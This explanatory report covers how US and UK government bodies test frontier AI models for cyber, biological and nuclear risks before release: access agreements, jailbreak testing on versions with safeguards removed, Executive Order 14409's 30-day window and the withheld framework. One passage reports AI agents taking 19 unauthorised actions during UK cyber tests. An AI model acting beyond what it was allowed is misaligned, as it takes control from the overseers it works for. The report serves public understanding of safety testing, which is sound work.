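# How governments and AI developers test models for national-security risks before release: the arrangements, their precedents and their limits

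## What pre-release national-security testing is and who takes part

In pre-release national-security testing, people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before the public can use it. They try to find out whether the model could help someone attack computer networks or make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the United States and Britain, government bodies do much of this testing. They concentrate on "frontier" models, the most capable at the time, and usually need the developer's consent.

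Governments and developers began testing models together because neither has all the knowledge needed to judge the risks. A developer's engineers can run the model as often as they like and switch off its protections, but they do not know which networks a foreign intelligence service is trying to enter this year. They also may not read classified weapon designs without government permission, so they may be unable to tell whether an answer about metalworking is textbook material or the step that a bomb-maker lacked. Officials have that knowledge and are responsible for defending likely targets such as ministries, hospitals and banks, but without access to the model they can only guess at what it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private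 company struggles to evaluate the risk alone.

Governments and developers can together draw up a risk map (a descriptive term, not an official one), which records which harmful tasks a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, who would gain from its help and which targets are vulnerable to them. In a hypothetical case, a model can find flaws in the control software of water pumps. It refuses such requests from ordinary users but complies if an expert persists. Foreign military hackers could find the same flaws without the model, but criminal gangs could not, and several hundred small utilities run the software unpatched. The developer's staff can establish what the model finds and when it refuses, but only someone with intelligence on the gangs and knowledge of the utilities can judge how much difference a release would make.

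### Flaws, safeguards and secrets

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner does not want, such as reveal passwords. The program's maker fixes the mistake with a patch. Specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers can use it before the maker knows about it, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Attackers and defenders search for the same mistakes, so a model that helps a bank's security team find them will also help a thief, unless something stops it.

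A model's safeguards are the training, filters and account checks meant to keep it from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a way round them, such as presenting a forbidden request as fiction or cutting it into innocent-looking pieces, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. Testers want to know what the model can do with its safeguards off and how much effort it takes to defeat them when they are on. Developers frequently give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI. Slides from NIST (2026) add that CAISI's memoranda with partners can include a waiver of the terms of service so that staff may try jailbreaks.

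Governments classify information, or restrict access to it, when its disclosure would damage national security. American officials mark it confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how serious they expect the damage would be. To read it, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a reason to know that particular information. An engineer without a clearance may therefore never learn why a government tester found a model's answer alarming, even if the engineer helped build the model.

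### Licensing, purchasing and self-assessment

A company needs a licence to operate a reactor or sell a drug, but American testing of AI models is not a licensing requirement. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for a classified threshold of cyber capability and a voluntary period of government access. Under one of its clauses, nothing in that scheme authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

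Some commentators question whether the testing is still voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the process used in the summer of 2026 had no legal basis and rested on government pressure and the developers' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. This criticism has some weight, since in those same weeks the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Even so, a company can legally decline a voluntary test and receives no certificate for completing one. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says that hardly anyone expects a test to certify a model as safe, and that the likelier benefit to the government is early knowledge of coming capabilities,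 for attack as well as defence.

Testing for government purchase has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether a product suits federal staff. A model could suit them very well and still be dangerous if a criminal used it. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the memorandum is meant to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, dates the partnership to March 2026.

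Developers also assess their own models before release and publish much of what they find. Their staff know the models best, but the company loses money if a launch is delayed, and the staff lack access to classified information about threats. Private evaluators fall between developers and governments. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, does pre-release testing when a company gives it early access, but it has no state intelligence to draw on.

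### The government bodies

CAISI is the American companies' main point of contact in government. The Biden administration created its forerunner, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "pro-innovation". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its primary role largely unchanged. In late September 2026, the President ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards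 for Super Intelligence. The new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes. CAISI remains the more convenient name because the body did most of its published testing under it.

CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, which mainly cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40, including some of models that had not yet been released. It works through voluntary agreements and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists measuring dangers among its duties, along with guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Finding a leading American model dangerous would fulfil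 the first of these duties but complicate the others.

The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce supplies CAISI with specialists from other agencies. Its founding members in November 2024 included NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part. The agencies jointly develop tests and assess risks. One of the taskforce's stated goals is to distribute findings to national-security agencies for use in their own missions.

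The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those above the classified threshold.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government systems. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly advises the private operators of power lines or hospitals. The June order also directs it to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA therefore has a strong interest in early warning and fast repair. In autumn 2026, it issued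 ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation with CAISSI and NSA's newly named Super Intelligence Security Center, ExecutiveGov reported.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. It has no general power over AI releases, but it contributes expertise that a company could not lawfully assemble for itself. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet (having experts try to break the system) since April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, after a year of such work NNSA gave the company a curated list of indicators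 that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. The company could use this list without seeing the secret knowledge behind it. Together, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, an AI system that sorts content automatically, to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was set up in 2023 and tests frontier models, often before launch. It too relies on developers' cooperation, because it has no statutory right to demand a model. It publishes some of its findings. The latest, announced on 1 December 2026 and reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, is that two OpenAI models solved a simulated attack on a company network which had taken five months to design, build and secure. The faster model took just over five hours.

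### Developers, and testers who are also users

The main developers taking part are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Each decides which version of a model to hand over and when. Unless a government steps in, each also decides whether to release the model. Developers gain expert knowledge from the tests and early notice of official objections, but they risk leaks of trade secrets and a delay while a rival launches.

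The government is also a customer. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had signed large AI deals with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft and was fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

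NSA is the clearest case of an agency that both tests models and uses them. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 40 organisations. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing Axios' unnamed sources, reported that NSA was one of them. TechSpot, relaying the Financial Times, reported that NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were stationed inside the agency. NSA would neither confirm nor deny this, and it is unclear whether the model has been used in live operations. Some of the agency later lost access to a newer version, according to the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. If these reports are right, the agency that judges how dangerous a model is also has a use for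 its dangerous capabilities. Its defensive staff want software flaws repaired quickly, but its offensive staff may prefer that flaws in foreign networks stay open.

The other bodies have less at stake. NSA's British counterparts have confirmed that they have access to Mythos through UK AISI. American civilian agencies wanted the model for their own networks, but their technology chiefs were waiting for clear direction on how to get it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). CAISI's parent institute, NIST, is a much more ordinary user, offering AI tools to its own researchers and office staff.

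### From 2023 to December 2026

Outside testing entered American policy through promises by AI companies. President Biden met AI executives at the White House on 21 July 2023 (Groll and Vasquez, 2023, *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks*), and leading companies committed to security testing before release, partly by outside experts. Biden issued an executive order that autumn, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (MeriTalk, *White House aims for AI action plan within 6 months*), but the testing body survived. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also survived in renegotiated form, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

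According to Expansión, Mythos appears to have triggered the Trump administration's later turn towards testing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that by early August 2026 officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, found that they would not disclose its contents. In October the President added a coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). It has 120 days to produce recommendations, so they are due in early 2027.

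| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | Groll and Vasquez, for the date |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI | Federal Register |
| April 2024 | NNSA begins testing Claude | Axios |
| August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | MeriTalk |
| 20 November 2024 | The institute forms the TRAINS Taskforce | NIST |
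| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order | MeriTalk |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI | FedScoop |
| April 2026 | Anthropic releases Mythos Preview to selected organisations only | Kanchwala |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The White House |
| Summer 2026 | Export-control order shuts down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days | De Mooy |
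| Early August 2026 | Officials finish the voluntary framework and withhold its contents | Constantin |
| Late September 2026 | President orders the term "Super Intelligence"; CAISI becomes CAISSI | Tom's Hardware, for the order |
| 4 October 2026 | President announces the Super Intelligence Force | Hindustan Times |
| 1 December 2026 | UK AISI reports that two OpenAI models solved its hardest cyber test | The Straits Times |

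Much of the system for testing models before release is less than three years old, and its rules are partly secret. How useful it is depends on who gets access to an unreleased model, what the testers learn from it, whom they tell, and who can object to the outcome.

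## The agreements that give governments early access

Most government access to unreleased models rests on memoranda of understanding, in which a government body and a developer write down what they intend to do, usually without making it legally enforceable. NIST has announced the American agreements but does not appear to have published their texts, so outsiders have to piece the terms together from press releases and the companies' accounts of the work. Britain has been more open. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversaw UK AISI at the time, published the full text of its agreement with Google as *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025).

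### What the agreements contain

Little of the British memorandum concerns model access. Two of its three main parts cover AI in public services and in science, including a possible version of Google's Gemini model for government departments. In the third, Google DeepMind promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum does not define "frontier", and "priority" could mean before the public or only before other outside researchers. It also does not specify which safeguards the company would remove, where the tests would take place or what the testers would have to report. It runs for 36 months but is voluntary and not legally binding, and it sets no notice period, so either party could apparently withdraw at any time. Because Google might also sell to British departments, the memorandum states that taking part would neither help nor hurt the company in future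 competitions for contracts.

The working rules for the tests are probably in documents that neither side has published. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two organisations had already collaborated for two years, partly on testing frontier models. The separate research memorandum they signed at the same time provides for shared data and joint publications. Its subjects include techniques for monitoring a model's written reasoning (Google DeepMind, 2025).

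Under the August 2024 memoranda, the US AI Safety Institute would receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The May 2026 agreements also cover evaluation before and after release, as well as other research. NIST has not explained who decides whether a model is major or how many days testers get.

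The companies' own accounts are the best guide to what testers receive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers versions of its systems ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on a weakly protected version and then refine it against stronger defences. They also saw the design of the safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and the live scores Anthropic's filters gave each request. OpenAI gave UK AISI roughly comparable access. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions unreleased prototypes of safeguards, models with certain protections removed and internal guidance on biological misuse. The company also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

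A criminal would have none of these advantages. OpenAI concedes that outsiders would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures UK AISI found. A jailbreak found this way therefore reveals a weakness worth fixing, but is poor evidence of how easily an ordinary user could have found it.

The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, meaning facilities and networks that only people with security clearances may use. There, officials can ask a model questions that contain classified information, which they could not safely do on a company's ordinary servers. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

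Developers learn at least some of the test results. In 2024 the US institute planned to work closely with its British partner and suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST described the aim of the 2026 agreements as "voluntary product improvements", so a company can ignore the advice. OpenAI and Anthropic have often taken it. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and OpenAI reports fixing them within one business day. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than only blocking that one attack. Companies have an interest in appearing responsive, but NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also reports that the work led to concrete security improvements.

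Confidentiality is the least publicly documented part of these arrangements. The British memorandum forbids the parties to process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. A company that hands over the design of its safeguards surely wants a promise of secrecy as well, but the public documents do not show what the testers promised, for how long, or which other agencies may see the material.

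### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute announced its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. NIST presented the planned evaluations as building on President Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments to his administration. The order was revoked within five months of the announcement, but the companies kept working with the institute and then with CAISI.

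By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements. NIST did not publish the changes and said only that the new versions reflected directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025. To the 2024 emphasis on research into evaluating and reducing risks, NIST added the purpose of helping the government understand the state of international AI competition. Test results can now also help officials judge how far American companies are ahead of foreign ones.

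Anthropic renegotiated its early-access agreement with CAISI during its dispute with the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that two lawsuits were still unresolved when CAISI announced the new terms. A company can evidently fight one part of the government in court while giving another part access to its unreleased models. This is some evidence for keeping the testing body separate from the agencies that buy or use AI.

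The agreements of 5 May 2026 brought in Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on data sets and repeatable procedures for adversarial assessments, in which testers deliberately provoke failures and misuse. It compares these assessments to stress tests of airbags and brakes.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that day, but some may have taken place after release, because the agreements also cover models already on the market. NIST did not disclose how many of the models were still unreleased or which companies had made them. Readers also cannot tell from the total how long any test lasted or whether a developer changed anything afterwards.

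Outsiders have since had little information to update the figure. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISI, had stopped publishing its research and lacked a permanent leader. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. As of May, according to Tom's Hardware, Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would give the centre permanent legal standing. The American agreements therefore depend on the developers' goodwill and the administration's continued interest in having a testing centre.

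### Joint tests and the British agreements

British officials were testing unreleased American models before the US institute had agreements of its own. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Two months later the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with the US government under the agreement, MeriTalk reported.

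In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how they divided the work on o1. Each ran its own tests of cyber capability and of software and AI development. Both also tested biological capability, but only the American institute published its results. Experts from NSA and CISA helped with the American cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological ones. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December, and published a summary on 18 December. They judged o1 largely comparable to earlier models, apart from some additional skill at cryptography challenges.

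The test also showed a weakness in this kind of access. The institutes had the model for a limited time, and their version had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. They adapted their set-up to compensate, but warned that a better-optimised version might score higher on many tests, and made no claims about other versions. A developer can therefore give early access as promised and still leave the government with incomplete information about the model the public will get.

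Britain's agreement with Microsoft, also from May 2026, may be narrower than the American one. Microsoft wrote about testing its frontier models with both governments. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* mentions methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations. Neither announcement commits Microsoft to giving the institute access to a model before release.

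### When access came late or not at all

ChatGPT Agent is a mild example of late testing. CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand how the system worked, but the team attacked the product only after OpenAI released it in July 2025. The flaws were fixed quickly, which was valuable, but for a time they were in a product that people were using.

Meta had no agreement when the other developers were signing theirs. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, citing the New York Times, reported in June 2026 that Meta was the only major AI developer that had not voluntarily submitted its models for review. Officials had been emailing requests to the company. Meta had released a new model, Muse Spark, in April, and its spokesman hoped to sign an agreement "soon". Tom's Hardware had written in May that every major American frontier developer was taking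 part, although Meta was not.

A developer with a long record of cooperation can also withhold a particular model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release that September. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. UK AISI could presumably test Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but that version blocks some of the cyber and biological work that national-security testers would most want to see.

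Nobody has publicly explained the decision. Washington may have influenced it. The US government had asked developers not to show new models to UK AISI before release, but had dropped the request by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. Another possible reason is caution after an accident. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. UK AISI had no legal power to overrule the decision.

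### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has such a power, but it appears to apply only once a model reaches the market. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or when it is investigating systemic risks, roughly those large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

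Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market. A developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the Act's criterion for high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The Commission may therefore learn of a powerful model early, but notice does not give officials a copy to test. On the wording of the Act, the Commission could not have demanded o1 in November 2024, when the American and British institutes in effect received it, even if it had already held all its present powers. It would also have difficulty demanding a model that a developer supplies only to selected American organisations, unless the developer sells another version of it in Europe.

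### Voluntary or compulsory access

Defenders of voluntary access can argue that it is fast. UK AISI was examining an unreleased Claude model within a year of being founded, without waiting for Parliament to define a frontier model or decide which versions a company must hand over. CAISI's agreements are deliberately flexible so that testers can respond to rapid advances in AI. A statute that names particular tests or amounts of computing power could be out of date before officials first use it. But flexible terms can be loosened as easily as tightened, and the public could not tell which happened when CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

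A better argument for voluntary agreements is that they encourage developers to be candid. A developer that expects a fine or a ban has reason to hand over the minimum and let its lawyers answer the questions. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases, and OpenAI's staff met UK AISI's about once a week. The companies also volunteered material that an official drafting a legal demand might not have known to ask for, such as the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. Microsoft likewise argues that testing for national-security risks has to be collaborative.

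Voluntary agreements do not remove that fear. American developers have all seen the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and they may now be guarded with officials even in talks that no law requires.

The main objection to voluntary access is that developers choose what the government tests and when. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is an overstatement, because staff at CAISI and UK AISI choose their own tests. But they still depend on the developer for the model, the version and the time. A company could offer its safest products promptly and delay access to its most worrying one without breaking any agreement that outsiders have seen.

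Developers have reasons not to refuse access. Meta came under official pressure and got bad publicity when it stayed out, and a company that wants government customers, or help with classified threats, has good reason to cooperate. These incentives work tolerably well between American companies and the US government, but less well for Britain, which has less to offer companies and less power to pressure them. The Mythos 5.1 episode suggests that Britain's access is weakest when the developer or the US government has a reason to refuse it.

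Governments can also combine compulsion and cooperation. A law could set the minimum, such as which models a developer must submit and how long before release, and leave prototypes, internal documents and weekly meetings to voluntary agreement. That would address selective access without making developers much less candid, provided that officials did not punish them for what they volunteered. Developers may support some steps in this direction. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for national legislation under which the federal government would lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI.

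## The classified threshold and the 30-day window in the United States

Without such a law, the United States relies on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself oblige a private company to act. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a new route by which developers could show the government their most capable models. The route concerns only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a nerve agent would fall outside the order. Officials would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to see such a model early.

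### Section 3, step by step

Three departments are in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They must first set up a classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. One might count, for instance, how many of 50 known software flaws a model can turn into working attacks. The officials must also set the threshold, the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn little more than whether its model meets the threshold.

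According to the text from the White House, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War before making "such a determination". He does not need their agreement. "Such a determination" is ambiguous because it follows a clause about setting the threshold. It may mean only that the NSA's director sets the threshold, or that he also decides which models have crossed it. If he only sets the threshold, the order names nobody to decide whether a particular model has crossed it.

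The remaining steps are up to the developer. It can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model before the public does. Officials' access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which the order leaves the agencies to work out.

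The window can last up to 30 days and has no minimum length. Section 3 sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, and no interval between release to the partners and release to the public. It also has no provision for a test that goes badly, so officials who find something alarming on the last day cannot use this section to extend the window or forbid the release.

Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. But the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them, export control,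 against Anthropic. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, its developer could not sue them for breaking the order, although a separate confidentiality agreement might give it some protection.

### An example with dates

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, has almost finished a model named Heron. It wants to give Heron to 20 banks, hospitals and water utilities on 3 March 2027 and to the public on 14 April.

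| Date in 2027 | Step | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Larkfield asks whether Heron is covered | The developer may ask but need not |
| 27 January | The NSA's director finds that it is | No deadline for the answer |
| 1 February | Officials get access to Heron | At most 30 days before the partners' release |
| 3 March | The 20 partners get Heron | Larkfield and the government choose them together |
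| 14 April | Larkfield releases Heron to the public | No set interval after the partners' release |

The public gets Heron 72 days after officials did. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly describes the 30-day window as ending when the partners get the model. Much of the press coverage, including The Record and the AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, described it as ending at public release. If that were right, officials would first see Heron on 15 March, 12 days after the partners.

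If the NSA's director took until 15 February to answer, only 16 days would remain before the partners' release, and Larkfield would have to accept a shorter test or postpone the release. Officials may also need to run Heron to find out whether it is covered. They could then have the model for well over 30 days in total, even if everyone complied with the order.

### From the May draft to the signed order

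President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May with technology executives present. He cancelled the signing because he disliked the text, and PBS reported that he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. That draft allowed 90 days for government testing. The Record wrote that industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days. The order the president eventually signed, without a ceremony, allowed 30.

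Reports conflict on whether the draft would have compelled companies to take part. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the proposed testing mandatory, whereas PBS says the draft was characterised as a voluntary collaboration. The PBS version is more plausible, given Just Security's point about the need for a statute, but a draft can contain provisions that a court would later strike down.

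The signed order also gave the NSA a larger role than it had under CAISI's agreements, where NSA specialists joined tests that CAISI led. Section 3 does not mention CAISI. The three departments must consult NIST, CAISI's parent, among other bodies when they design the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the determination. Tom's Hardware describes NIST as one of three agencies building the benchmark, which is a larger role than the order gives it.

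The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the decision to put an intelligence agency, the NSA, in the lead a significant institutional choice. The NSA has its own use for hacking tools, but it also knows how foreign hackers work and has staff cleared to read the classified evidence, which is a good practical reason for it to lead.

CAISI's agreements remain in force, so a developer may have to deal with two government testers of cyber capability. It is not publicly known whether they would share a copy of the model or compare results. The NSA wants more access than the order offers. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August that the agency's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part.

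### The framework that officials finished and withheld

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day, officials briefed companies, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. According to Constantin, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* reports that an official told Axios this did not mean the White House would publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told the companies at the briefing that they would not release the document and would hold a public event to promote it.

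The companies may have known little beforehand. Constantin writes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that the companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts can be true if the final text differed from the draft. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

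Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three who said that the review would not apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run or alter the model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Section 3 does not distinguish between the two, so the exemption must come from the framework. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exemption would hold "at least for now".

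The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it or tighten its filters, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release is more important for open models. Supporters of the exemption can fairly reply that open models are less capable, and that the most popular ones come from Chinese companies, which would probably not submit to an American review. But the experts CNN cites put open models only months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, an American company could soon publish the weights of a model as capable as those the government tested in August, and under the framework it would not be asked to show the model to anyone first.

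It is also somewhat unclear which closed models the framework covers. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that it applies to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking. His sources thought that companies and officials might interpret this differently. They expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX, which owns xAI. A state-of-the-art standard also rises as the best models improve, so a model covered in August 2026 might not be covered a year later, even though it could do just as much damage to an unpatched hospital network.

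The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) adds, again citing Axios' sources, that models under review would be kept in secure environments and that the developer's employees could make only limited use of them for the 30 days. This account is second-hand, and The Blaze also describes the whole framework as classified, which contradicts the official's remark. If the restriction exists, it would burden companies whose engineers use new models in their daily work.

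According to CBS News, the text was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained so on 13 October, when Conner's list of open questions included who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears not to have been released since. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and technology executives signed on 29 September, is a separate, public document. It covers how companies supervise themselves, whereas the August framework covers what they show the government. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee.

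Secrecy makes the scheme less useful even to the government. Semafor reported that companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, these controls used published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish a rough level of capability or computing power that triggers a review and keep the tests secret.

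If the threshold were published, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services would learn which skills the NSA worries about. These are reasons to keep the detailed benchmark secret, but they do not apply to the procedural parts of the framework, such as how quickly officials must answer a developer or who may handle its model. Officials did not classify those parts, so they have already decided that disclosing them would not damage national security.

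### What 30 days cost and what testers can do with them

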